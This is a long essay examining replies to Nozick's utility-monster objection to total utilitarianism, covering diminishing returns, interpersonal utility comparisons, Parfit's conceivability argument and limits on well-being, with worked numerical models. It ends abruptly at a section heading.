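# Replies to Nozick's utility monster: diminishing returns, limits on well-being, conceivability and acceptance

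## What is the utility monster, and what does the argument assume?

The utility monster is an imaginary being that gains more well-being from every sacrifice than its victims lose. The American philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as an objection to utilitarianism, the family of moral theories on which we ought to promote overall well-being. If the monster existed, utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it. Many philosophers regard the case as a damning counterexample. Others think that no such being could exist, or that nobody could measure its gains against our losses. Some utilitarians accept the sacrifice.

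### Well-being and resources

Nozick's target is total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of the online textbook *Introduction to Utilitarianism*, lists four commitments that all utilitarians share: outcomes determine what we ought to do; only well-being makes an outcome good or bad; a given amount of well-being has the same value in any life; and the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives in it. Counting everyone's well-being equally usually favours the poor and the powerless, but in this case it favours the monster, because a utilitarian cannot give the monster's happiness less weight just because it already has so much.

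Well-being, which philosophers also call utility or welfare, is how well a being's life goes for it. Hedonists think it consists of pleasant experience minus unpleasant experience, while others think it consists of satisfied desires or of having certain goods. Nozick's argument does not depend on which theory is right, though some of the replies do. The argument assumes that well-being is distinct from resources such as food, money and medicine, which are only means to it.

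Marginal utility is the extra well-being a being gets from one more unit of a resource. For people it usually falls, which economists call diminishing returns. A second coat, for example, does less good than the first. *The Equality Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023) gives this as a large part of why utilitarians care about equality. But a unit of well-being itself is, by definition, worth as much to someone who has plenty as to someone who has little. The paper cites the psychologist Joshua Greene, who thinks that people trying to imagine distributions of well-being end up picturing distributions of resources. Readers can easily make this mistake with the utility monster by picturing a glutton too full to enjoy most of its food, whereas Nozick's monster gets more good out of the last mouthful than the hungry would.

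The argument also assumes that units of well-being are meaningful. On the standard account, an outcome is worth 100 units to you if you ought to be indifferent between it and an even chance of 200 units or nothing. This lets us compare amounts of well-being within one life, but not between people, which the argument also requires.

### The passage on page 41

Nozick introduces the monster in "Moral Constraints and the State", a chapter mainly about the place of rights in morality. One could treat rights as a goal and try to keep the total number of violations low. It might then be right to punish an innocent man to calm a mob that would otherwise burn and kill throughout a neighbourhood, since one violation would prevent many. Nozick prefers to treat rights as side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, however good.

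Nozick tests the idea on animals, which most people do not think have such protection. He considers "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", a position that permits us to sacrifice an animal whenever the benefit to others exceeds the animal's loss but forbids us to treat a human being that way. The label refers to Immanuel Kant's principle that people are ends and never merely means. A more thoroughgoing utilitarian adds up the utility of people and animals together. Nozick objects to this view with the example of utility monsters. Whenever we sacrifice someone to them, they make "enormously greater gains in utility" than the victim's loss. The theory then seems to require, "unacceptably", that all of us go into "the monster's maw". He adds that if people are "utility devourers" with respect to animals, always gaining far more from an animal's sacrifice than the animal loses,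 then even the mixed position makes animals too subordinate.

So Nozick makes people the victims in one sentence and the monsters in the next. He does not describe the monster, give numbers, or explain how it gains so much. Later writers have had to supply these details, and some have altered his words. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* prints "gains of utility", which is harmless. Walter Barta's *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (2021) prints "sums of utility", which can mislead, because a sum suggests how well off the monster is in total, while Nozick wrote about how much a sacrifice adds.

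### A small case

A page before the monster appears, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* lays out utilitarian reasoning as a grid. Each row is a policy, each column an individual, and each entry that individual's utility under the policy. The utilitarian adds up each row and picks the policy with the largest total. Suppose ten people and a monster all start at 20 units, and a sacrifice takes 5 units from each of the ten people and gives the monster 60.

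| Policy | Each of the ten people | The monster | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sacrifice | 20 | 20 | 220 |
| One sacrifice | 15 | 80 | 230 |
| Four sacrifices | 0 | 260 | 260 |

The ten lose 50 between them, the monster gains 60, and the sum rises by 10. Nozick stipulated that the monster gains more from *any* sacrifice than the others lose, so the same reasoning applies again when each person has 15 units, then 10, then 5, until the ten have nothing left. Averaging instead of adding leads to the same conclusion while the population stays the same. The mean rises from 20 to about 20.9 after one sacrifice and to 23.6 after four.

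The gain of 60 also comes to 6 units for each 5 that a person gives up. So at any single step, the monster needs to gain only slightly more than its victims lose, not "enormously" more, as Nozick has it. The difficulty is that however much the monster has already consumed, the next share of resources must still benefit it more than it would benefit the people who go without. The monster's total well-being must also be able to keep rising. If eight billion people each lost 5 units, it would have to gain more than 40 billion.

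Barta makes the first of these demands part of the definition of a utility monster, which has "greater marginal utility than all other persons in all situations". On a graph of well-being against goods, this monster's line stays straight and steep while an ordinary person's flattens out. Barta's closest human example is someone with an implant that empties the stomach as it fills, so fullness never ends the pleasure of eating.

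### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. A being is possible that gains more well-being from every sacrifice than its victims lose.
2. We can compare the being's gains with the victims' losses on a single scale.
3. If such a being existed, total utilitarianism would require us to sacrifice everyone else to it.
4. Sacrificing everyone else to it would be wrong.

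It follows that total utilitarianism is false.

Critics have given three reasons to deny that the being is possible (premise 1): diminishing returns, limits on how well any life can go, and our inability to conceive of a life that good, a reply Derek Parfit made famous. Others question premise 2 because they doubt that anyone can compare well-being across different beings. Nozick noticed this difficulty but did not connect it with the monster. In a footnote four pages later, he remarks that comparing members of different species is far harder than comparing people with one another. Utilitarians who accept the unwelcome implication and keep the theory deny that the sacrifice would be wrong (premise 4).

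Total utilitarians offer an account of what makes acts right in any situation, so a merely possible case can count against it, as Barta points out in reply to Parfit. Pointing out that nobody has ever met a utility monster therefore does not answer premise 1. It is harder to say how remote a possibility can be before we stop trusting our reactions to it.

Premise 3 is true by definition for the usual form of utilitarianism, on which the act that produces the most well-being is right and every other act is wrong. But many leading utilitarians now prefer what *Types of Utilitarianism* calls the scalar form. Scalar utilitarians rank acts from better to worse and recognise no fundamental line between right and wrong, so strictly they don't *require* any act. I doubt this reply would have persuaded Nozick.

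Scalar utilitarians still have to rank feeding everyone to the monster above every alternative, and a critic can restate premise 4 as the claim that some alternative is better.

Nozick's only support for premise 4 is the word "unacceptably", and most readers have not asked for more. But a few pages later he is much less sure about a similar case. Visitors from another planet have passed through all our stages of moral development and, they tell us, fourteen more. They claim that they may sacrifice us for their own well-being. Nozick observes that two theories fit our judgements about real situations equally well. On one, nobody may ever sacrifice a person; on the other, people may not sacrifice one another for other people's sake, but they may be sacrificed for higher beings. He does not choose between them. The cases differ because the utility monster has only a greater capacity to benefit,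 with no claim to moral superiority. Still, some of the confidence in premise 4 may come from the word "monster".

### Demandingness and rights

Chappell tries to separate several objections that readers may have to the utility monster. One is that morality cannot ask so much of anyone, for any cause. People raise the same objection when a utilitarian tells a comfortable family to give most of its income to the starving. Another is that it is wrong to harm some people in order to benefit others. Nozick's example of authorities punishing an innocent man to calm a mob illustrates this objection just as well. On Chappell's reading, the monster adds a single beneficiary whose interests override everyone else's.

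To set aside objections about demandingness and rights, Chappell supposes that the resources at stake belong to nobody yet. He applies this to a different monster, one in immense suffering, but it also works for Nozick's. Suppose that a heap of supplies would give ten people 5 units of well-being each if they shared it, and would give Nozick's monster 60 if it took everything. Nobody has to give anything up, and letting the monster have the heap violates no one's rights, but total utilitarians must still give it everything. Anyone who finds that verdict wrong is objecting to something that neither demandingness nor rights can explain.

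Whether Nozick meant only this is doubtful. He wrote of sacrifice, in a chapter about what we may not do to people.

### Separate persons

Eight pages before the monster appears in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick objects to using people for others' benefit, however the outcome looks. He starts from ordinary prudence. We put up with the dentist now to avoid worse pain later, so why should some people not bear burdens so that others gain more? Nozick answers that the dentist's patient gets the benefit, whereas the person we sacrifice for others "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". He holds that there are only separate people, each with one life. John Rawls had made much the same criticism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), charging utilitarians with extending to a whole society the principle of choice for one man. Rawls went on to look for principles that everyone would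 agree to under suitable conditions, while Nozick turned to side constraints.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* objects that Nozick writes as though utilitarians believed in a social entity whose good the sacrifice serves, which they need not. They can hold that it is rational to reduce harm wherever it falls, and that the visit to the dentist is the special case in which only one person is involved. To resist this, Nozick has to maintain that a benefit makes a loss worthwhile only when both fall within the same life. Even then, he needs a further step to show that whoever imposes the loss wrongs the victim, because that is a stronger claim than that no gain to others justifies the loss.

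Utilitarians also have a more direct answer, set out in *Separateness of Persons*, from the same textbook as the chapter on types of utilitarianism. The people who stand to benefit are separate individuals too, with only one life each. Anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help the needy already accepts that we may sometimes make one person worse off for another's good. Utilitarians also don't have to treat people as interchangeable containers of happiness. They can regret each of the ten losses in the small case for the sake of the person who suffers it, and still conclude that the monster's gain outweighs them.

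Another way to take the separateness of persons seriously is to refuse to add up different people's interests. T. M. Scanlon imagines Jones, who is trapped in a television transmitter room in severe pain. We can spare him an hour of pain only by interrupting a football broadcast. Most people would help Jones however many viewers were watching. But if we go by the strongest individual claim, and measure strength by how much each party stands to gain or lose, the monster does better than it does when we add interests up. Its claim to 60 units beats any one person's claim to keep 5, and so would a claim to 6, even though the total would then fall by 44. Refusing to add protects the ten people only if the worse off also get some priority. Fischer (2024), in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, complains that existing interpretations of the objection are often unclear or let consequentialists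 off too easily, and the monster example supports at least the complaint about clarity.

Nozick's complaint about using people does not depend on whether utility monsters are possible. If one ordinary person loses 5 units of well-being so that another gains 6, the total rises by 1, and a total utilitarian approves. But the person who lost 5 got nothing in return, and that is what Nozick is complaining about. He objects to trades of this size immediately before he introduces the monster. The principle he is discussing there would let us make one person suffer to spare an animal slightly greater suffering, and he finds it too permissive even when the one we spare is another person. Proof that returns always diminish, or that every life has a ceiling on well-being, might protect total utilitarians from the monster example, but it would not answer his objection to trades between ordinary people.

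## Would diminishing returns stop the monster, and can its gains be compared with our losses?

If each further share benefited the monster less than the one before, a utilitarian would at some point do more good by giving the next share to someone else. How soon depends on how much better the monster is than we are at turning resources into well-being, and on how steeply its returns diminish.

### Dividing the world's resources

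Suppose a utilitarian has a fixed stock of resources to divide among N ordinary people and one monster. An ordinary person with x units of resources has well-being u(x) and marginal utility x^(−η). The exponent η measures how steeply returns diminish. When η = 1, u is the logarithm of x, and each doubling of a person's resources adds the same amount of well-being. When η = 0, returns are constant. The monster's well-being is k·u(x), so one more unit does it k times as much good as it would do an ordinary person with the same resources.

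The sum of well-being is greatest when the last unit does equal good wherever it goes, because otherwise moving it would raise the total. With x units for each person and m for the monster, the condition is

x^(−η) = k · m^(−η), which gives m = k^(1/η) · x.

The monster gets k^(1/η) times an ordinary person's share, and its fraction of the whole stock is k^(1/η) ÷ (N + k^(1/η)). In a world of 8 billion people, this comes to:

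| η | What the monster gets if k = 1,000 | The k it needs to take half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 ordinary shares, or one part in 250 million | 64 billion billion |
| 1 | 1,000 ordinary shares, or one part in 8 million | 8 billion |
| 0.5 | 1 million ordinary shares, or one part in 8,000 | about 89,000 |
| 0.1 | all but a trace | about 10 |
| 0 | everything | any k above 1 takes everything |

With logarithmic returns, a monster a thousand times as efficient as we are would take only about one eight-millionth of an equal share from each of us, far less than the sacrifice Nozick describes. But if returns diminish much more slowly, at η = 0.1, a monster only ten times as efficient gets about half of the world's resources. The result also depends on how many people there are. In a lifeboat with ten people, the thousandfold monster would get 99 per cent of the supplies even with logarithmic returns.

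The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth set up the same problem nearly a century before Nozick. Baccini (2025) explains in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* that Edgeworth's first book (1877) modelled the pleasure of every sentient being as a common function with diminishing returns, multiplied by that being's own "capacity for pleasure". This capacity is the k in the formula above.

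Two years later, in *The Hedonical Calculus*, Edgeworth worked out the division step by step. He first gave everyone enough to reach the zero-point of happiness, then handed out the rest in small increments. The first increment went to someone with the highest capacity for happiness, and the next went to another such person, because the first recipient's returns had already begun to fall. People with the next highest capacity got an increment only when the top group had received so much that it would do them more good than it would do the top group.

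Edgeworth accepted the result that "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means" and reprinted the essay in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He also believed that capacity for pleasure rises with evolution and is inherited, and he used this to defend the privileges of birth and of the male sex. Baccini argues that the inequality came from Edgeworth's initial assumption that capacities vary, and that his mathematics made existing hierarchies look natural.

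Yet Edgeworth thought that no surplus of refined pleasures could make up for extreme physical privation, and that in a famine even beings with unequal capacities for pleasure should get equal shares. Nozick defines his monster as a being whose pleasures do make up for our privation.

### If the monster's returns never fall

Nozick can avoid the calculation by stipulating that the monster's returns are constant. Ghatanathoah (2012), in *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this to be the point of the example. On this reading, utilitarians favour sharing only because human beings have diminishing returns, and place no value on equality itself. Edgeworth had drawn the same conclusion, treating equal division as merely what the calculation recommends among beings of equal capacity.

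Ghatanathoah proposes valuing equality separately, with additions to each value counting for less the more of it we already have. The world would then be better if the monster shared something, however productive it was. Ghatanathoah admits that a society enslaved by a very talented monster could still be better than one in which a less talented monster shares, but it would never be the best society available. But anyone who adopts this remedy is no longer a total utilitarian, and so has conceded Nozick's point.

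How dangerous a monster with constant returns is depends on its rate of return. Suppose ordinary people have logarithmic returns and the monster gets 0.01 units of well-being from each unit of resources. A utilitarian would give each person 100 units, where their marginal utility falls to 0.01, and give the monster the rest. Barta calls this a sub-optimal monster and compares it to a king who lets his peasants eat, though never until they are satisfied, and keeps the rest for his court. If 100 units are enough for a decent life, few people would object strongly to this arrangement. But if the monster got 10 units of well-being from each unit of resources, each person would receive only 0.1 units of resources.

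If utility is logarithmic in resources, a person's marginal utility rises without limit as their resources run out, so maximizing total utility would never give the monster everything they have, however much utility it gets from each unit. But a starving person can lose no more than their life, and unless that loss is infinite, Nozick can make the monster's gain per unit large enough to outweigh it.

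Barta tries another way of ruling out constant returns. A being whose well-being always rises with its resources would need infinite resources to be fully provided for. Nobody can supply those, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But Barta concedes that we can redescribe the monster as a being that should get everything there is, which we could supply.

### Monsters that are worse off than their victims

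The allocation does not depend on how well off the monster is. The economist Gregory Ponthiere (2022) builds on this fact in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, where he defines a utility monster as a being that gains more well-being from an additional unit of resources than other people do, whatever its total well-being.

Suppose 100 units of resources are divided between Ann, whose well-being is ln x (the natural logarithm of her resources), and a monster whose well-being is 9 ln x − 50. Their total well-being is greatest when the monster gets 90 units and Ann gets 10, which puts the monster's well-being at about −9.5 and Ann's at about 2.3. Subtracting 50 lowers the monster's well-being but doesn't change how much it gains from each extra unit, so maximizing the total still gives it 90 units, even though it is worse off than Ann.

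Ponthiere argues against Derek Parfit, who held that the monster's life would have to be millions of times better than ours. Ponthiere is right that it need not be, but this helps Nozick less than it may seem. Take the world of 8 billion people with logarithmic returns and a monster with k = 8 billion. Moving from equal division to the division with the greatest sum lowers each person's well-being by about 0.7 units and raises the monster's by about 177 billion. The monster's well-being can start as low as we like, but it must still rise by the same amount, and a limit on a being's range of well-being would rule out that rise wherever it started.

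A being can also count as a utility monster without taking everything, so Ponthiere adds a parameter, S, for the fraction of an equal share that ordinary people keep. A being is an S-utility monster if, when each ordinary person has that fraction and the being has all the rest, an extra unit would still do it at least as much good as it would do anyone else. A utilitarian would then leave ordinary people at most that fraction. With S = 0 they get nothing. With S = 0.1 they keep at most a tenth of an equal share, which requires a k of about 72 billion in the logarithmic world of 8 billion people. How low S must be before the division becomes unacceptable is a moral judgement, not a mathematical one.

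If there were two identical monsters, neither would pass this test, because neither would gain more from resources than the other. Ordinary people would be no better off, and Nozick wrote of monsters in the plural. Ponthiere therefore defines an S-collective utility monster as a group whose members, dividing their resources equally among themselves, would leave everyone else at most a fraction S of an equal share.

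He applies the idea to people who live long. Suppose N people have lives of ordinary length and O people live K times as long, and everyone gets the same well-being from the same resources in any one period. Someone who must stretch a given stock over more years has less to spend in each of them, and so gains more from an extra unit. A utilitarian evens out resources per year of life, which gives each long-lived person K times as much over a lifetime. If the whole stock is X, an ordinary person gets X/(N + OK), whereas equal division would have given them X/(N + O). Their portion is at most a fraction S of an equal share when

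K ≥ 1/S + (1/S − 1) · N/O.

The median age at death in Australia is 84 for women and 78 for men. If we split the population at the median, the longer-lived half live on average 25 to 30 years longer, or about 40 per cent, so K = 1.4. This makes them a collective monster for any S above about 0.83. That leaves the shorter-lived with 83 per cent of an equal share, but exactly as much per year of life as anyone else. Ponthiere accepts that we may see nothing wrong with this.

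When the two groups are the same size, the condition simplifies to K ≥ 2/S − 1. To reduce the short-lived to a tenth of an equal share, the others would have to live 19 times as long, or 1,330 years if a short life lasts 70. A single long-lived person among 8 billion would have to live about 8 billion times as long as everyone else to reduce them to even half of an equal share. Ponthiere's abstract nevertheless describes Nozick's objection as "most relevant for real-world aging societies", but these figures do not support that description.

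### Can anyone measure k?

The number k measures how much more good a unit of resources does the monster than it would do us. If we cannot compare one being's well-being with another's, there is no such number, and premise 2 of Nozick's argument fails.

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) denied that science could make such comparisons. If we disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, we can ask A or watch what A chooses. But suppose A has an income of £1,000, B has £2,000, and each claims to get more satisfaction than the other from an extra pound. Asking them would not settle the matter, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction. Robbins imagines someone from another civilisation who assures us that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. We could not prove him wrong, or ourselves right. In the terms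 used above, he claims that his caste has a k of 10. With logarithmic returns, a utilitarian who believed him would give each member of his caste ten times the income of a member of the inferior caste.

According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, most economists came to accept Robbins's position. But the position was narrower than its reputation suggests. Robbins thought it sensible to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, and believed that societies which did otherwise were unstable. He insisted only that this assumption is a convention, which we can defend as convenient or morally right but not as a scientific finding. That need not trouble moral philosophers. Since Nozick stipulates how much his monster gains, it does not matter that we could never check. The objection threatens his example only if there is no fact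 about how the monster's gains compare with our losses.

John Harsanyi, an economist and a utilitarian, thought that we can compare different people's gains. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) points out that we do this all the time, for instance when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. Utilitarians need to compare only differences in well-being, not who is better off overall. This is why subtracting 50 from the monster's well-being did not change its share.

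Harsanyi argues that people get different amounts of satisfaction from the same resources because of their genes, education and experience. If we knew the psychological laws that connect these characteristics to satisfaction, we could work out anyone's well-being from their characteristics and resources. We know little about those laws, so we often get comparisons wrong, especially across cultures, but a mistaken comparison is still meaningful. He admits that if a group of people claim great enjoyment from an esoteric kind of abstract art that we don't enjoy, we may have no way to tell whether they are deceiving themselves. A monster with pleasures that no human has ever felt would be even harder to assess.

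In 1955 Harsanyi used imagined preferences to argue for utilitarianism. He proposed that we judge a society impartially by asking how much we would want to live in it if we had an equal chance of being put in anyone's place. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, an online essay, quotes his conclusion that a rational person would then rank societies by their average well-being.

In the small case of ten people and a monster, this method favours the monster, because the sacrifices raise the average. Harsanyi's rational chooser would accept ten chances in eleven of ending up with nothing. If Harsanyi's answer to Robbins succeeds, it restores Nozick's premise that the monster's gains can be compared with our losses, and Harsanyi's own argument from such comparisons supports the sacrifice.

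### The zero-one rule

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman considers the theory that well-being is simply the satisfaction of preferences. On that theory, your utility is only how high an outcome stands in your own ranking. If the ranking gives the order of outcomes but not the distances between them, the claim that the monster always gains *more* than its victims makes no sense. If it also gives distances but has no top or bottom, it extends infinitely far above and below every outcome, so we still cannot say whose position is higher.

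Hausman argues that we can compare people's well-being only when each person's ranking has a top, a bottom and distances between its options. We should then set the bottom of everyone's scale at 0 and the top at 1, which is called the zero-one rule. Other philosophers had debated whether the rule is fair, but Hausman thinks the preference theory leaves no alternative, because someone at the bottom has no preferences satisfied and nobody can have fewer. To call one person's bottom lower than another's, we would need some other idea of well-being.

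The rule excludes Nozick's monster by construction. The most any being can gain is 1, by rising from the worst outcome in its ranking to the best. If being sacrificed takes an ordinary person from 0.5 to 0, two victims' losses cancel that gain, and a third victim makes the sacrifice a net loss.

But if mice have preferences, the rule also implies that taking one mouse from its worst possible life to its best counts for as much as doing the same for a person. A commenter on an online summary of Hausman's paper objects that even a bacterium would count equally. Another commenter replies that bacteria may have no preferences that matter morally, but accepts that animals would probably get the same weight as humans.

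Mice also need few resources to be satisfied. Suppose the resources that raise one person from 0 to 1 could instead do the same for a thousand mice. A utilitarian who follows the zero-one rule gets a thousand units of well-being by giving the resources to the mice and one unit by giving them to the person. The mice are then a collective monster in Ponthiere's sense, because their well-being responds so strongly to resources. Baccini records Edgeworth's observation that what keeps a hundred capuchin monkeys happy might not feed twenty philosophers. Edgeworth could reply that each philosopher has a greater capacity for happiness than a monkey does, but anyone who adopts the zero-one rule cannot say this.

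Hausman does not recommend the rule as a defence of utilitarianism. He thinks its results are implausible even among humans. For example, the rule counts people who are good at imagining bliss as worse off, because whatever they have falls further short of the best life they can picture. He concludes that well-being is not the satisfaction of preferences. A hedonist has no reason to adopt the rule, since one being's best experience may be more pleasant than another's. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman does not show that the zero-one rule is the only possible one. She adds that if a theory of well-being must permit ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories fail too.

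### Using both replies together

Utilitarians who reply that nobody can compare the monster's gains with our losses can no longer use diminishing returns to argue for sharing. Robbins raised his doubts about comparison to attack that argument, which says that a rich man's last pound does him less good than it would do a poor man, so moving it raises the total. Diminishing returns imply only that the rich man's last pound does him less good than his first did. To conclude that the poor man would gain more, we have to compare the two men. Without comparisons, utilitarians also have no total to maximise.

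They could try to limit the doubt to the monster by arguing that humans are alike enough for Harsanyi's method to work among them, but that the monster is too strange. Total utilitarianism would then not determine whether to feed everyone to the monster, which is not much better than the conclusion Nozick complained of. The same doubt would also apply to animals, whose treatment led Nozick to the example.

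The zero-one rule avoids this problem because it is a way of making comparisons. A utilitarian can consistently combine it with diminishing returns to rule out Nozick's monster, but would then have to feed the mice.

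## Can one being be well off enough to outweigh everyone else?

A monster that could turn resources into well-being without limit would still need a life that could contain that much well-being. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that a being whose well-being outweighed that of billions of people would have to be better off than we can imagine, and that this casts doubt on Nozick's example.

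### Parfit's argument

Parfit fills in the details that Nozick left out by imagining a world where several billion people live on starvation rations and everything else goes to the monster. A small fraction of the monster's wealth would end their misery. If this distribution still produces the greatest sum of well-being, that fraction must do the monster more good than it would do billions of starving people. So the monster's life must be millions of times better than the best life we have come across.

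He then asks us to think of the luckiest person we know and consider what a life a million times as worth living would be like. The gap between that life and ours must resemble the gap between our lives at their best and those of barely conscious creatures, such as Plato's "contented oysters".

If anything, Parfit understates the figure. Suppose the best human life is worth 100 units and starvation takes 50 units from each of 8 billion people. To outweigh that loss, the monster must gain more than 400 billion units, which is 4 billion times the value of the best human life. If 1 per cent of its wealth would restore everyone's 50 units, the monster must also get more than 400 billion units from its last 1 per cent alone. Unless its returns increase as it consumes more, every earlier 1 per cent did it at least as much good, so it gets more than 40 trillion units in all.

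Parfit calls a being well off enough to outweigh everyone else a "deep impossibility". He means that it could exist only if the laws of nature, including the laws of human nature, were very different, not that the idea contradicts itself. He calls a case merely technically impossible if changing some assumptions about the available resources would make it possible.

### Levels and gains

"A million times as much worth living" is a ratio, which makes sense only on a scale with a true zero. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because zero on that scale is just the freezing point of water. But a rise of twenty degrees is twice as large as a rise of ten.

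Kitcher (2000), in *Parfit's Puzzle*, spells out the assumptions behind Parfit's use of ratios. A single number must measure how well each person's whole life goes, these numbers must be comparable between people, and zero must mark the point at which a life becomes worth living. Kitcher also sets the best lives we know at 100, but this choice of unit is arbitrary, unlike the choice of zero.

Suppose an ordinary person's well-being is 1 and the monster's is 1,000,000, so the monster's life is a million times as good. If we move the zero by adding 999 to both numbers, they become 1,000 and 1,000,999, and the monster's life is only about a thousand times as good, though every gain and loss stays the same size. Nozick's argument requires only that we can compare gains with losses, so it would still work if well-being had no true zero. Parfit's wording would not, because it relies on how many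 times as good one life is as another.

Parfit came to distrust exact ratios, and in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016) he denied that five minutes of ecstasy could be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement. A rough "millions of times" may escape this objection, but restating the argument in terms of gains is safer. In the example above, the monster must be able to gain more than 400 billion units, wherever it starts. This applies even to Ponthiere's monster, which is worse off than its victims.

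### What a limit on well-being would do

Suppose that a being's well-being cannot rise above one level or fall below another, and call the distance between them its range, R. If each of N victims loses L units, the victims lose N × L between them, and the being can gain at most R. The sacrifice can raise the sum only if

N × L < R, or N < R/L.

Suppose a being's well-being can range over 10,000 units, a hundred times the distance from a life barely worth living to the best human life. If each victim loses 50 units, the being's gain can outweigh the losses of fewer than 200 people. To outweigh the losses of 8 billion, it would need a range 40 million times as large.

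Starting in misery gives the monster more to gain, but its gain is still limited. If its range runs from −5,000 to 5,000, starting at the bottom lets it gain the full 10,000, and it still cannot outweigh 200 people. If it starts at zero, it can gain only 5,000 and cannot outweigh even 100. Hausman's zero-one rule is the special case in which every being has a range of 1.

The limit leaves total utilitarians with some uncomfortable verdicts. They would still have to sacrifice a village of 150 people to this being if it gained the full 10,000, because the villagers would lose only 7,500. The being could also take up to about a millionth of a unit from each person on Earth. The formula also covers only one monster, and just over 40 million beings with this range could together outweigh 8 billion people.

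A limit on well-being must also be low enough to prevent one being from outweighing everyone else. If the most any being could gain were a trillion units, one being could still outweigh all of us.

### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

Diminishing returns put a ceiling on well-being only if the gains shrink fast enough. Parfit illustrates the mathematics in a discussion of how much value extra people add. If the additions are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they shrink towards zero, but their sum eventually exceeds any number. If they are worth 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum never exceeds 2.

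In the model from the previous section, in which marginal utility is x^(−η), the dividing line is at η = 1.

| η | Well-being from x units of resources | As resources grow | As resources run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1/x | rises towards a ceiling of 0 | falls without limit |
| 1 | ln x | rises without limit | falls without limit |
| 0.5 | 2√x | rises without limit | falls to a floor of 0 |

If well-being grows with the logarithm of resources, it has no upper limit but rises very slowly. An ordinary person would then need more resources than the universe contains to gain even a few hundred units. But only the supply of resources prevents a larger gain, and Nozick can overcome this by raising k, the monster's advantage in turning resources into well-being. To exclude the monster altogether, a utilitarian needs a reason to think that the well-being in a single life has an upper limit.

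### Fifty years, or an even chance of a hundred

Chappell offers such a reason. Suppose you could have fifty more years of good life for certain, or toss a coin to get either a hundred good years or instant death. Ageing would not weaken you in either case. Tossing the coin seems irrational. But if a hundred good years were worth twice as much to you as fifty, the two options would be equally good. So the second fifty years must be worth less than the first.

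Chappell suggests that much of our lifetime well-being depends on core projects, which we can complete within a normal lifespan. Dying too early to complete them is a great loss, whereas further years add only a little. If that is right, we could not create a utility monster just by giving someone many centuries of good life.

*How Group Lives Go Well* (2025) describes Jack, who wants to specialise in treating substance abuse. His life may go better overall if he achieves this, even if his well-being at each moment then adds up to less. A life's value is therefore not simply the sum of the well-being at each moment. But the paper still takes a life's value to rise, in general, with the amount of well-being in it, which allows for a life whose value has no upper limit.

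The coin toss does not establish a ceiling either. Suppose the value of a life equalled the square root of its remaining years. Fifty years would be worth about 7.1 and a hundred years 10. An even chance of a hundred years would therefore be worth only 5, and you would refuse it. But square roots have no upper limit, and you would toss the coin for anything over 200 years. To establish a ceiling, Chappell would need us to refuse the toss however long the prize, even for a billion good years. Some people would refuse, but we can be much less confident about that choice than about the original one.

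Core projects also vary with the being that has them. Ours fit into a human lifespan, but a being that expected to live for a million years might have projects that took most of that time, and dying at ninety would cut them short. The argument also doesn't cover intensity. Even if extra years add little, each year might still be far better than any of ours.

In *The Monstrous Conclusion*, Stroppa cites philosophers who disagree about whether a happy life stops improving as it gets longer. Stroppa is unconvinced that anyone has shown that well-being has an upper limit. Economists often assume a limit, but mainly to avoid paradoxes about gambles with unlimited prizes, and there are other ways to avoid the paradoxes.

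Even a limit on well-being might not rule out utility monsters. In *The Utility Monster*, a talk at the University of Toronto, Lee (2025) defines the monster as a being whose life contains more welfare goods than a whole population of excellent human lives combined. On this definition, the monster need not have an especially good life. Lee argues that we must either accept that a world containing only such a monster can be better than any world of excellent human lives, or give up some other plausible premise.

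### Suffering may have no limit

The calculation with R and L protects us only if the range has a bottom as well as a top. Parfit thought that the badness of suffering has no limit. He compared a hell in which ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years with one in which ten million people suffer just as badly for fifty years minus a day. The second is clearly worse, and Parfit found it very implausible that extra suffering matters less when there is already a great deal of it.

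This concerns suffering spread over many people. Chappell cites it, but his argument needs suffering within one life to have no limit. He imagines an immortal being that suffers immensely at every moment. Extending the claim from many lives to one is plausible, because suffering has no equivalent of a completed core project. The millionth year of torture would hurt as much as the first. If a year of agony is worth −100 units, a being facing 4 billion such years is 400 billion units below zero, and rescuing it completely would offset the losses of 8 billion people who each gave up 50 units.

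So a ceiling excludes only monsters whose gains would have to come mainly from happiness, not Chappell's negative utility monster, whose gains come from relief.

A view that limits how good a life can be, but not how bad, also needs care. Suppose that the good parts of a life can never add more than 100 units, while every year of agony subtracts 10, and that a very long life contains ninety-nine wonderful years and one year of agony in each century. After ten centuries, the agony has cancelled all the good that the life can ever contain, and any further century makes the life worse than nothing.

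Parfit found a similar problem when he considered limiting the value of happiness, but not the badness of suffering, across a whole population. The existence of a large enough population would then be bad overall, even if all but one in every ten billion people had wonderful lives, so he gave up the view. The problem is easier to avoid within a single life. We can limit the balance of good over bad instead of the good alone, and the long life then stays close to the limit.

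### From "we cannot imagine it" to "it is impossible"

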